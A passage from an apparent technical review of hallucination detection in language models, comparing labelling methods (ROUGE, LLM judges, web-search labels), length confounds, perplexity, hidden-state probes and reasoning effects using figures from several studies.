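With 10% errors in each group, a true AUROC of 0.75 would appear as 0.70. Every detector's score moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so their ranking doesn't change as long as $a + b$ is less than 1. Random errors therefore can't explain why length scored 0.934 on NQ-Open with ROUGE labels and 0.634 with the judge's labels. ROUGE's errors must be related to length, as its formula suggests.

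Many detectors' scores are also related to answer length. The probability of a whole answer tends to fall with each extra token, so a detector that flags low-probability answers will tend to flag long ones, and ROUGE-based labels will tend to mark those same answers as hallucinations. Janiak and colleagues found that perplexity had a correlation of 0.84 with length on Llama but a negative correlation on Mistral. The same labels could therefore raise perplexity's measured performance on one model and lower it on another.

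Janiak and colleagues also repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which added words without changing the facts. With ROUGE labels, AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. They don't name the detector, though the starting AUROC matches perplexity's.

### When length is real evidence

Length was somewhat informative even with the judge's labels, with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.69. It beat perplexity on all three question sets for Mistral but on none for Llama. When the prompt included examples, the average length of ten sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 on Mistral, close to the 0.732 of semantic entropy, a much more complicated method.

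Santilli and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about length. In their tests on four models and four question sets, answer length was competitive with established detectors when word overlap determined the labels, but ranked last when a judge did. Their prompt asked for one brief but complete sentence, so answer lengths may have varied too little to be useful.

*HalluCXR* (2026), which tested models on chest X-rays, supports this explanation. Length predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.782 overall but only 0.449 on narrow questions, where all the answers were short. Length can matter a great deal when it varies more. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found that, in one dataset, the hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of a model's responses to 85% in the longest fifth. One likely reason is that longer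 responses contain more claims, any of which could be false.

A correlation with length is therefore not enough to dismiss a detector. A better test is whether the detector still works among answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divided answers into four equal groups by length, and its detector had an AUROC of at least 0.955 in each. Another test is whether the score still correlates with length after controlling for correctness. In *The First Token Knows*, this adjustment shrank the correlation between first-token confidence and length on PopQA from about −0.14 to −0.03. On TriviaQA, the correlation remained as strong as −0.18 for one model, so length may have had a small influence there.

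### Better thresholds and better judges

Lowering ROUGE's cut-off would let many correct but wordy answers pass. Valjakka and colleagues compared automatic labels with human ones for 900 answers from three models, and found that the best cut-offs were between 0.03 and 0.07. At 0.05, a correct answer to a question with a one-word reference could have up to 39 words and still pass. But the lower cut-offs also accepted many false answers. For Llama-3-8B, the best cut-off rejected 15 correct answers and accepted 70 hallucinated ones.

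A language-model judge can do much better than word overlap, but the result depends on its instructions. When Valjakka and colleagues told judges to count any claim that the reference did not support as a hallucination, GPT-5.4 rejected 98% of the Mistral answers that a person had accepted. It rejected 27% when the instructions allowed true additions. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 19% under the first instructions and 16% under the second, so it seems to have accepted true additions even under the stricter wording.

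These judges also made more errors on long answers. With the better instructions, the three most accurate judges disagreed with the human labels on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Replacing ROUGE with a judge therefore weakens the link between answer length and labelling errors, but may not remove it.

In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Word overlap supplied the labels in 28% of them, and only 14 of the 61 papers with automatic labels had compared those labels with human ones. In their own experiments with seven uncertainty scores, poor labels harmed the best scores most. The score that ranked first with human labels often ranked between fourth and sixth with poor labels.

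With many labelling rules available, researchers can also pick one that favours a particular detector. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much this could help, using the average result from several judges as the reference. Perplexity was among the three best methods in 12.5% of their tests with the reference labels, but in 44.4% when they chose the most favourable rule. For minimum token probability, the figure rose from 12.5% to 50%.

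## Long answers with many facts

Long answers, like the biographies, need a label for each detail rather than one for the whole text. In the biography experiment, other models scored ChatGPT's text, whereas Obeso, Arditi and colleagues used each model's own probabilities to score its long answers in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. Perplexity worked better in that study than likelihood had on the biographies, but most of its flags would still be wrong if 15% of the details were hallucinated. Flagging a whole answer because of one suspect detail makes the false alarms much worse.

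### Labels from a web search

Obeso and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B answer prompts from LongFact, a set of requests for factual information, and HealthBench, a set of medical questions. The LongFact prompts asked for as many specific names, numbers and dates as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer, usually names, dates, quantities or citations, and searched the web for evidence on each one. Unlike in the biographies, commas and words like "is" don't count.

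Claude labelled each entity as supported, unsupported or impossible to verify, and entities in the last two groups counted as hallucinated. A true but obscure detail could therefore count as a hallucination.

A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 42. For a larger test, Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. Claude found 729 of them (80.6%) and wrongly labelled 15.8% of the unchanged entities as hallucinated. It missed the other 175 errors because it didn't pick them out as entities. In the main experiment, such errors would be left out of the scoring instead of being counted as correct.

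The wrong labels matter more when hallucinations are rare. If half of 1,000 entities were hallucinated, Claude would, at the measured rates, find 403 hallucinations and wrongly label 79 correct entities as hallucinated, so 16% of its hallucination labels would be wrong. If only 150 were hallucinated, it would find 121 and wrongly label 134 correct entities, so more than half of its hallucination labels would be wrong. Even a perfect detector would then have a measured AUROC of only 0.74, assuming that the labelling errors were unrelated to its scores.

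The best detector in the experiment reached 0.90. Probably either hallucinations were much more common than 15%, which is plausible when prompts demand so many specifics, or the detector had partly learned to predict Claude's mistakes from training labels that Claude produced in the same way.

### Perplexity for each entity

Obeso and colleagues scored each entity by the highest perplexity of any token in it. If a model writes "born in 2002" and only the last two digits are uncertain, those digits determine the score.

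The table shows the results, including recall at a 10% false positive rate. The last two columns give the corresponding precision at two prevalences. TriviaQA answers are short, so each has a single scored entity.

| Questions | Model | AUROC | Recall | Precision at 15% prevalence | Precision at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 8B | 0.76 | 36% | 39% | 16% |
| LongFact | 70B | 0.71 | 30% | 35% | 14% |
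| HealthBench | 8B | 0.65 | 20% | 26% | 10% |
| HealthBench | 70B | 0.64 | 24% | 29% | 11% |
| TriviaQA | 8B | 0.90 | 75% | 57% | 28% |
| TriviaQA | 70B | 0.81 | 50% | 47% | 21% |

If 15% of 1,000 entities in the 70B model's LongFact answers were hallucinated, the detector would flag 130 entities. Only 45 of those flags would be correct, and the detector would miss the other 105 hallucinations. It would do worse on medical answers.

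The TriviaQA results are probably too favourable. Obeso and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and kept only questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. This filter removes most borderline questions. For example, a question that the model has a 60% chance of answering correctly has only a 9% chance of being kept. This may help explain why token entropy reached an AUROC of 0.94 for the 8B model on TriviaQA, while first-token confidence reached only 0.79 for the same model in *The First Token Knows*.

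Semantic entropy didn't solve the problem on long answers. To compute it for an entity, Obeso and colleagues sampled ten continuations of the text just before that entity. On the 70B model's LongFact answers, semantic entropy and perplexity both had an AUROC of 0.71. One likely reason is that a long answer could continue with many different true facts, so the continuations can differ in meaning even when all of them are true.

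### When one suspect entity flags the whole answer

Suppose a user wants a warning on any answer that contains a suspect entity. If an answer has $n$ correct entities and the detector wrongly flags each with probability $F$, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{at least one false alarm}) = 1 - (1 - F)^n$$

| Correct entities | $F$ = 10% | $F$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |
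| 50 | 99% | 39% |

With 20 entities and a false positive rate of 10%, about seven in eight entirely correct answers would get a warning.

In 1,000 answers with 20 entities each, where each entity independently has a 5% chance of being hallucinated, about 642 answers would contain at least one hallucination and 358 would contain none. With perplexity's 30% recall for the 70B model on LongFact, the detector would flag 588 of the 642 and 315 of the 358. Its recall for whole answers would be 92%, but its precision would be 65%, barely above the 64% that random flagging would achieve. Only 262 of the 588 correctly flagged answers would have a flag on a hallucinated entity, and the rest would be flagged correctly by luck.

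False alarms are unlikely to be independent in practice. If the subject of a biography is obscure, many correct details may look uncertain at once. Suppose the false positive rate is 2% in half of the answers and 18% in the other half. The average is still 10%, but the chance of at least one false alarm among 20 correct entities falls from 88% to 66%. Most correct answers would still get a warning.

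A stricter threshold could reduce these false warnings. Flagging only 10% of correct 20-entity answers requires a false positive rate of about 0.5% per entity. If scores follow two bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier estimate for trivia answers, perplexity would then catch only about 4% of hallucinated entities. The same assumption predicts a recall of 30% at a false positive rate of 10%, which matches the measured figure, but it may be less accurate at a rate as low as 0.5%.

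### Averaging over a page or taking the worst token

Averaging avoids this build-up of false alarms but can hide an error. Suppose a page has 300 tokens, and 299 of them have an average negative log-probability of 0.20. The remaining token belongs to a wrong date and has a probability of 0.05, so its negative log-probability is 3.0. The page's perplexity is

$$\exp\left(\frac{299 \times 0.20 + 3.0}{300}\right) = 1.23$$

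Without the wrong date, the answer's perplexity would be 1.22. That difference is too small for any useful threshold to depend on, even though the date's own perplexity is 1/0.05, or 20.

Scoring a page by its highest token perplexity would make the date stand out, but an unusual surname or the first item in a list could also have a probability below 0.05. If 1% of correct tokens have a probability that low, a correct page of 300 tokens has a 95% chance of containing at least one, again assuming independence. Nearly every page would then have a high score, even if it contained no errors.

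Scoring each entity by its worst token is a compromise that reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. In one test set, half of the entities had five tokens or fewer, and a tenth had about 13 or more. If each correct token independently has a 2% chance of being flagged, a five-token entity has about a 10% chance of a false alarm and a 13-token entity has about a 23% chance. Long names and citations would therefore trigger more false alarms than short dates.

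*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, by Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, combines an average with a maximum. The method collects token entropies from a reference set of answers. For any entropy $z$, let $\hat{F}_0(z)$ be the share of those tokens with an entropy of $z$ or less. The calibrated entropy score (CES) of a new answer is

$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{\hat{F}_0(\bar{h}) \times \hat{F}_0(h_{\max})}$$

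where $\bar{h}$ is its mean token entropy and $h_{\max}$ its highest. For "She was born in Leeds", these were 0.42 and 1.03. If 75% of the reference tokens have an entropy of 0.42 or less and 90% have one of 1.03 or less, the score is 0.82.

Villani and colleagues ran 80 experiments, testing ten models on eight sets of questions with fairly short answers. In 72 experiments, token entropies in hallucinated and correct answers had significantly different distributions, but the differences were small. In the median experiment, the share of tokens flagged in hallucinated answers was at most ten percentage points higher than the share flagged in correct ones, whatever the entropy threshold.

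They also subtracted the mean from each distribution to test whether the shapes differed. The distributions then differed significantly in all 80 experiments. Oddly, removing the difference in means made them easier to tell apart. This may be because many tokens in both distributions have an entropy near zero, so subtracting different means shifts these two clusters apart and creates a new difference.

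Using the shape of the distribution barely improved detection. CES had a median AUROC of 0.653, against 0.652 for perplexity. It beat the other single-answer scores in 43 of the 80 experiments, so the gain was fairly consistent but too small to matter for most uses. Villani and colleagues also built the reference distribution from the same answers they used for testing.

CES would probably add even less on long answers, which Villani and colleagues did not test. If the tokens of a correct answer are independent draws from the reference distribution, the expected value of $\hat{F}_0(h_{\max})$ is about $m/(m+1)$ for an answer of $m$ tokens, or 0.83 for five tokens and 0.997 for 300. In a long answer, this value is therefore close to 1 whether or not the answer contains an error, and the score depends almost entirely on the mean.

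Villani and colleagues prove that detection error rates fall exponentially as answers get longer, but their proof assumes that every token in a hallucinated answer comes from a different entropy distribution than the tokens in a correct answer. In a page-long answer with one wrong date, nearly all the tokens come from the distribution for correct answers.

### Probes on hidden states

Obeso and colleagues got much better results with probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's internal calculations. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of hallucination:

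$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the hidden state of token $i$, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are the learned weights, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe uses a layer about 95% of the way through the model. The language model itself doesn't change.

A LoRA probe also trains low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights in the layers before the probe. The adapters change the hidden states to make hallucinated tokens easier to recognise.

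Training first teaches the probe to give every token in a hallucinated entity a high score, then gradually shifts to rewarding only the highest score in each entity. This matters because labels cover whole entities, while the error may be only in the last digits of a year.

These are the results on the 70B model's LongFact answers, again at a false positive rate of 10%.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | Precision at 15% prevalence | Precision at 5% prevalence |
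|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% | 35% | 14% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 41% | 17% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 53% | 25% |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 72% | 56% | 28% |

The LoRA probe catches more than twice as many hallucinations as perplexity at the same false positive rate. At a prevalence of 5%, however, nearly three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. Catching every hallucination would raise precision only to 34%, so a large improvement would require a lower false positive rate.

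The probe does not make flagging whole answers much more precise either. In the earlier example with 20 entities per answer, its precision would be 66%, compared with 65% for perplexity.

Probes use a model's hidden states, which contain more information than perplexity, a measure based only on the probability of one token at each position. If a model gives a probability of 0.30 to both a correct film title in a list and an invented birthplace, their perplexities are identical, but their hidden states may differ. Obeso and colleagues cite earlier research that found patterns in hidden states corresponding to whether a model knows an entity. A token's hidden state also reflects the token itself, whereas its probability is calculated just before the model writes it.

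Part of the main probes' advantage over perplexity comes from training on about 25,000 labelled samples, whereas perplexity needs no labels. But the LoRA probes also worked on medical answers from HealthBench, which were not in their training data, with an AUROC of 0.90 for the 8B model and 0.91 for the 70B model. The probes performed similarly across types of entity, so they were not simply flagging types that are often wrong, such as dates.

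The probes seem to measure more than the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text. When Obeso and colleagues used a probe on one model to check another model's text, AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when it checked its own model's text. A probe may therefore use its model's information about the subject, or general signs that a detail is invented, neither of which requires the hidden states of the model that wrote the text.

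Asking a model directly was less effective. When the two Llama models judged whether sentences in their own long answers contained hallucinations, AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.68.

### What the probes cost

Linear probes add almost no computation while the model writes, but labelling their training data requires many web searches. With only 2,000 labelled answers each, LoRA probes on three other models still reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.89 on LongFact.

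LoRA probes can also make the model's answers worse, because the adapters change the calculations that produce its text. Without a safeguard, the 8B model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. A judge preferred the altered model's answers to the original's only 36% of the time. Adding a penalty for changing the model's token probabilities raised these figures to 71.2% and 53%, and lowered the probe's AUROC by only 0.004.

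Using the probe to stop hallucinations has a larger drawback. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. If any token's score passed 0.5, the system stopped writing and declined to answer. The counts below for the 70B model are the published percentages scaled to 1,000 questions.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the probe | 212 | 549 | 239 |
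| With the probe | 96 | 95 | 809 |

The probe removed 83% of the wrong answers but also 55% of the correct ones. Across all five models, the method removed 46% to 71% of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues conclude that this makes it impractical where users expect both accuracy and helpfulness.

Precision alone would make the probe look more useful than it is. If the probe changed only which questions the 70B model declined, 80% of the answers it removed were wrong. But 72% of the original answers were wrong, so removing answers at random would have done nearly as well.

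### Detectors trained on another model's text

A detector can also work from the finished text alone, without the generating model's probabilities or hidden states. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models to estimate the probability that each token is part of an error. They used about 49,000 mathematics solutions written by GPT-4o-mini, in which four other language models had marked the errors. GPT-5 and o3 labeled the test data.

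On incorrect solutions to Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter detector had a token-level F1 of 0.65, an AUROC of 0.89 and an AUPRC of 0.75. QwQ-32B, a much larger model that reasons in writing before it marks errors, had an F1 of 0.55. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest F1 of the three, at 0.71.

Larger detectors mainly reduced false alarms. The smallest one, with 0.6 billion parameters, had almost the same F1 as the largest (0.64), but it flagged 5.2% of the tokens in correct solutions, compared with 1.3% for the largest. Even the lower rate averages six or seven flagged tokens per 500-token solution. A rule that rejects any solution with a flagged token would reject nearly every correct solution if the flags were spread evenly, but only a few if the flags were concentrated in those few.

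These results may not carry over to biographies or medical advice. A mistake in a calculation often conflicts with the problem or an earlier step, so a detector can find it by checking the working, but a wrong birth date may not conflict with anything else in the text.

The detector trained only on mathematics had difficulty even with programming, where its F1 was 0.49 on one set of problems. Adding programming examples to its training raised the F1 to 0.74, but the share of tokens it flagged in correct programs also rose, from 1.0% to 4.9%.

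Min and colleagues also compared ways to combine token scores into one score for a solution. For each problem that GPT-4o-mini had got wrong, they generated ten new solutions and chose the one with the lowest score. The chosen solution was correct 31.8% of the time when they averaged over all tokens, and 34.3% when they averaged over only the most suspect tenth. These percentages are consistent with a test of 236 cases, so the difference would be only six cases.

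Scoring each solution by its least suspect token did slightly better still, at 35.2%. This is surprising because that token is unlikely to be part of an error. The detector may raise its scores throughout a bad solution, so even the least suspect token's score gives some information about the whole solution.

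## Errors made with high confidence

False alarms were the main problem in most experiments so far. Flagging only the least probable answers reduces them, but the detector then misses more hallucinations, starting with those to which the model assigned the highest probability. Recall therefore depends on the threshold as well as the signal, and researchers choose thresholds in different ways.

### How the threshold rule changes recall

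A detector that flags low-probability text misses wrong answers that the model rates as probable, such as a popular misconception or a false detail that fits the rest of the sentence. It also flags correct answers that happen to be improbable, such as those with an unusual surname or one of many equally good wordings. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other.

Here are the thresholds that three common rules would choose for the earlier example of 1,000 invented answers, 150 of them hallucinated.

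| Rule | Flag if perplexity is | Hallucinations missed | Correct answers flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest mistakes in total | never flag | 150 | 0 | 0% |
| Highest F1 | above 3 | 90 | 85 | 40% |
| Fewest mistakes, with both classes weighted equally | above 2 | 30 | 340 | 80% |

Because hallucinations are uncommon and the signal is weak, flagging nothing makes the fewest mistakes. When the signal is even weaker, the F1 rule can instead flag everything, as it did for claim-conditioned probability (CCP) on the biographies.

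### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A model could be confidently wrong simply because it has learned something false. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, set out to exclude that explanation by testing models only on questions they could already answer. They used TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and proceeded in three steps:

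1. Ask each question in a plain format, with three worked examples in the prompt. Generate one greedy answer and five sampled ones, and keep the question only if the model consistently gives the exact correct answer.
2. Ask it again after a longer introduction. In one version, a child wants help with a school project. In the other, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, a student called Bob only needs to pass a test.
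3. If the greedy answer is now wrong, measure how certain the model was.

They measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by the gap between the two most probable tokens at that position, and by semantic entropy. They set the threshold between certain and uncertain answers where it made the fewest mistakes on equal numbers of hallucinated and correct answers, as in the last row of the table above. When they kept the natural proportions, in which hallucinations were rarer, more hallucinations counted as certain and fewer correct answers as uncertain.

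For two versions of Mistral-7B, 10% to 40% of hallucinations were above the certainty threshold, depending on the prompt and the certainty measure. A detector that flagged answers below the threshold would have missed these. It would also have flagged many correct answers, even though the model had just shown that it had the relevant knowledge.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, seemed to make models more confident in their errors. With the child prompt, about 20% of hallucinations had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the original Mistral and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version. The larger Gemma-2-27B was about as certain of its wrong answers as Gemma-2-9B, or slightly more so.

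Labelling errors probably don't explain these results. Simhi and colleagues discarded between 10% and 45% of the apparent hallucinations because they might have been correct answers worded differently.

Confident errors also recur on the same questions more often than chance would predict. For the instruction-tuned Mistral on TriviaQA, 36% of the questions that produced confident hallucinations under at least one of the two prompts did so under both, compared with 8% for randomly chosen sets of hallucinations of the same size. But this doesn't prove that confident errors have a separate cause, because some questions may produce high first-token probabilities under almost any prompt, whether the answer is right or wrong.

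The 10% to 40% range is also not an estimate for ordinary use, since it excludes questions the model couldn't answer and comes from prompts chosen because they cause errors. The prompt about Bob is especially hard to interpret because it describes him as the weaker of two students, so a model might write a wrong answer to suit the character. The child prompt doesn't have this problem.

*HACK* (2025) sorts hallucinations by the same two properties, knowledge and certainty. Token probabilities measure only certainty, so they can't show whether a model that answered wrongly would have answered correctly if the question had been worded differently.

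### The same measures on four kinds of task

Confident errors are more common on some tasks than on others. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Relevance of Uncertainty Estimators for LLM Hallucination*, compared 46 uncertainty measures on four tasks, using Mistral-7B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2:

- **Answers from a source.** These were summaries and other responses from RAGTruth. A response counted as hallucinated if human annotators had marked at least one hallucinated passage in it.
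- **Short facts.** The models answered questions based on Wikipedia pages, without seeing the pages. The results exclude responses in which a model declined to answer.
- **Long articles.** The models wrote long answers, again without the Wikipedia pages.
- **Nonexistent things.** The questions were about invented names, and the correct response was to decline.

A larger Llama model labelled the responses in the last three tasks. The table shows the range of prevalence across the three models, and the mean AUROC of three token-probability measures and of answer length alone.

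| Task | Prevalence | Sequence probability | Perplexity | Mean token entropy | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from a source | 57–67% | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Short facts | 86–93% | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Long articles | 74–89% | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Nonexistent things | 83–96% | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.70 |

Sequence probability here is the total negative log-probability of a response, so it tends to rise with length.

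Precision can hardly be low at these prevalences, and even guessing would reach an AUPRC between 0.74 and 0.96 on the last three tasks. On answers from a source, the best of 45 measures reached an AUPRC of 0.70 for each of the two Llama models, where guessing would reach 0.62 and 0.57, and 0.84 for Mistral, where guessing would reach 0.67.

The larger problem is missed hallucinations. Suppose a user accepts false alarms on only 10% of correct responses, and the scores for correct and hallucinated responses follow bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier estimates. At its mean AUROC, sequence probability would then catch about 31% of the wrong short facts, 22% of the hallucinated answers from a source and 14% of the long articles labelled as hallucinated. In the films and biographies, where thresholds were looser, recall was 93% for perplexity and 74% for likelihood.

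#### When hallucinations look more confident than correct answers

When models answered from a source, perplexity detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.56 for Mistral but 0.41 and 0.35 for the two Llama models, whose hallucinated responses therefore tended to have lower perplexity than their correct ones. When the larger Llama was asked about nonexistent things, the AUROC was 0.25, which means that a randomly chosen invented description would have lower perplexity than a randomly chosen correct refusal three times out of four.

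Length may explain much of this. On the same questions, length alone distinguished inventions from refusals with an AUROC of 0.87, so the inventions were usually longer. A long description contains many predictable words, which lower its perplexity, while a short refusal has few of them and could begin in many ways. A detector that flags high perplexity would tend to flag the cautious responses and miss the inventions.

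Length also accounts for part of sequence probability's success. Agnimo and colleagues divided answers based on a source into five groups of similar length. For Mistral, sequence probability had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.75 in every group. For both Llama models, the AUROC fell to about 0.5 or below, which suggests that sequence probability had mostly been measuring length.

#### No measure works everywhere

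CCP, which ignores uncertainty about wording, was one of the more consistent measures. Its mean AUROC was 0.61 on answers based on a source, 0.72 on short facts, 0.62 on long articles and 0.73 on nonexistent things. It did much better on these tasks than on the biographies, where it scored much smaller units.

A measure's rank on one task barely predicted its rank on another. For a given model, rankings on different tasks had an average correlation of only 0.09 to 0.13, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Rankings for different models on the same task agreed better, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.71. Testing a detector on trivia therefore gives little indication of how well it will work on summaries, even with the same model.

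Detection also depends on the kind of error. For answers based on a source, the best AUROC for detecting contradictions of the source was 0.68, 0.75 and 0.72 for the three models, compared with 0.58, 0.67 and 0.68 for detecting unsupported additions. One possible reason is that a model can add something true and well known that the source doesn't mention. Such an addition counts as hallucinated under a faithfulness label, even though the model can reasonably assign it a high probability.

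The low scores on long articles are harder to interpret because the labels also penalise brevity. The quality score combines the share of claims that Wikipedia supports with the number of supported claims, up to a target of 32. An article with ten claims, all supported, scores

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 10/32}{1 + 10/32} = 0.476$$

which is below the cut-off of 0.5, so it counts as hallucinated despite having no errors. For the larger Llama, 86% of articles fell below the cut-off on the combined score, but only 63% did on the share of supported claims alone. Some of the apparently confident errors in this task may therefore be short, accurate articles.

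### Reasoning before the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This usually makes them more accurate, but it also makes their remaining errors look more confident, because the final answer mostly repeats the conclusion the reasoning has already reached.

Suppose a model must choose between A and B. Its reasoning leads to A 60% of the time and to B 40% of the time, and it then writes the option it reached with a probability of 0.99. Averaged over all the lines of reasoning $r$ it could have written, the probability of A is

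$$P(A \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(A \mid x, r) = 0.6 \times 0.99 + 0.4 \times 0.01 = 0.598$$

The model is quite unsure between the two options, but in any single response the final token has a probability of 0.99, whether it is A or B. The uncertainty is in the choice of reasoning, so a detector that scores only the final token can't measure it.

Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, using three sets of multiple-choice questions: ARC-Challenge (school science), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and MMLU (many academic subjects). They ran Llama-3.1-8B and a version of Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and counted every wrong answer as a hallucination. Each arrow in the table shows the change from answering directly to reasoning first.

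| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Fall in entropy | AUROC of token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | ARC-Challenge | 91% → 98% | 72% | 0.86 → 0.77 |
| Llama | CommonsenseQA | 90% → 95% | 49% | 0.80 → 0.75 |
| Llama | MMLU | 81% → 92% | 54% | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| DeepSeek version | ARC-Challenge | 67% → 88% | 93% | 0.78 → 0.70 |
| DeepSeek version | CommonsenseQA | 59% → 72% | 93% | 0.73 → 0.68 |
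| DeepSeek version | MMLU | 55% → 77% | 87% | 0.72 → 0.64 |

AUROC fell in every row, and two other reasoning prompts also lowered it on every set for both models. When the DeepSeek version answered ARC-Challenge questions directly, its wrong answers tended to have lower probabilities than its right ones. After it had reasoned, both had similarly high probabilities. After reasoning, it also made 2.7 times as many errors on MMLU as the ordinary Llama but had half the entropy, so lower entropy does not reliably indicate which of two models is more accurate.

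Llama got only about 27 of the 1,172 ARC-Challenge questions wrong after reasoning, so the 0.77 in the first row is uncertain. MMLU gives firmer evidence because it has 14,042 questions. The fall in AUROC may also have a less worrying cause, which is that reasoning mainly corrects errors the model was unsure about. The remaining errors would then be the confident ones, even if reasoning didn't make the model more confident in any of them.

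The greater accuracy also lowers precision. Under the bell-curve assumption and at 80% recall, a detector on Llama's MMLU answers would have about 34% precision without reasoning and 14% with it. Most of this drop comes from the smaller share of wrong answers, which fell from 19% to 8%. Even if AUROC had stayed at 0.80, precision would have fallen to about 17%.

Sampling several responses can recover some of the lost uncertainty, since different lines of reasoning may reach different answers. In further tests with open questions and news summaries, Cheng and colleagues found that methods that compare several responses held up better than those based on a model's internal states or its assessment of its own answer. When models used reasoning, the more advanced detectors also lost their usual advantage over perplexity.

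### When a wrong association wins

Sampling doesn't help if the model reaches the same wrong answer every time. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for such errors when the model has the knowledge it needs. One question asks which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with an act called the All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model chooses Clapton. The model may link the record label, which fits both men, more strongly to Clapton.

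In this account, a question activates several competing associations, which Tong and colleagues call keys. Let $k_r$ be the key that leads to the right answer, $k_w$ the one that leads to the wrong answer and $x$ the question. Under some simplifying assumptions, the odds of a right answer are

$$\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \propto \frac{P(k_r)}{P(k_w)} \times \frac{P(x \mid k_r)}{P(x \mid k_w)}$$

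The first fraction compares how common the two keys were in training, and the second compares how strongly each is linked to the question. Suppose the wrong key was ten times as common, the question fits the right key twice as well, and the two sides of the formula are equal. The wrong answer then has odds of 5 to 1, or a probability of 0.83. If the wrong key had been only twice as common, the odds would be even and the model would look uncertain. The same kind of conflict can therefore produce an error that a probability flag catches or one that it misses.

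To test the role of frequency, Tong and colleagues further trained three models on facts about fictional people and varied how often certain facts appeared. As the difference in frequency grew, all three models increasingly favoured the answer linked to the more frequent fact. The size of the effect varied about tenfold between models.

They also removed the influence of individual keywords from 1,066 questions about scientists. This shifted the model's preference between the two candidate answers by about as much when its original answer was right (0.50 on average) as when it was wrong (0.45). A strong association between a keyword and an answer therefore doesn't by itself indicate an error. Pairs of keywords that favoured opposite answers were somewhat more common in questions the model got wrong (19%) than in those it got right (14%).

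Their detector removes the most influential keyword and asks the question again. The correct answer often gains support if the original answer was wrong, while the model more often becomes unsure if it was right. On questions about scientists for which the model had the relevant knowledge, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.91. However, it compares two candidate answers, so an open question would first need a plausible alternative.

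Tong and colleagues divide hallucinations into four types and match each with a method of detection:

| Type of error | What goes wrong | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable inference | The model's answer varies between attempts | Uncertainty measures |
| Context distraction | A misleading association outweighs the right one | Removing keywords |
| Missing knowledge | The model never learned the fact | Checking outside evidence |
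| Wrong knowledge | The model learned something false | Checking outside evidence |

A model that lacks the relevant knowledge can still give a wrong answer with high confidence, because it may fill the gap with a common default. Asked where an obscure Canadian was born, it might give "Toronto" a probability of 0.80 because many Canadians were born there. A probability flag would probably miss that error, while a search for the person's birthplace could catch it. The usual argument for probability flags is that a model without the relevant knowledge will spread its probability over many answers. The trivia results support that argument to some extent, since first-token confidence did well on PopQA, where the models got most answers wrong.

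## Calibration and what a token probability means

The 0.80 for "Toronto" could be accurate in one sense. If 80% of texts that begin this way continue with "Toronto", the model has predicted the text well, even if this particular person was born somewhere else. Three questions about a token probability are easy to confuse:

- Does it match the text? Of all the tokens to which a model gives 80%, about 80% should turn out to be the next token in real writing.
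- Does it match the truth? Of all the claims to which a model gives 80%, about 80% should be true.
- Does it rank claims? False claims should tend to get lower probabilities than true ones.

The precision a detector can reach at a given recall depends only on how it ranks the items it scores. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this property "sensitivity" to distinguish it from calibration.

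### A calibrated model that ranks claims backwards

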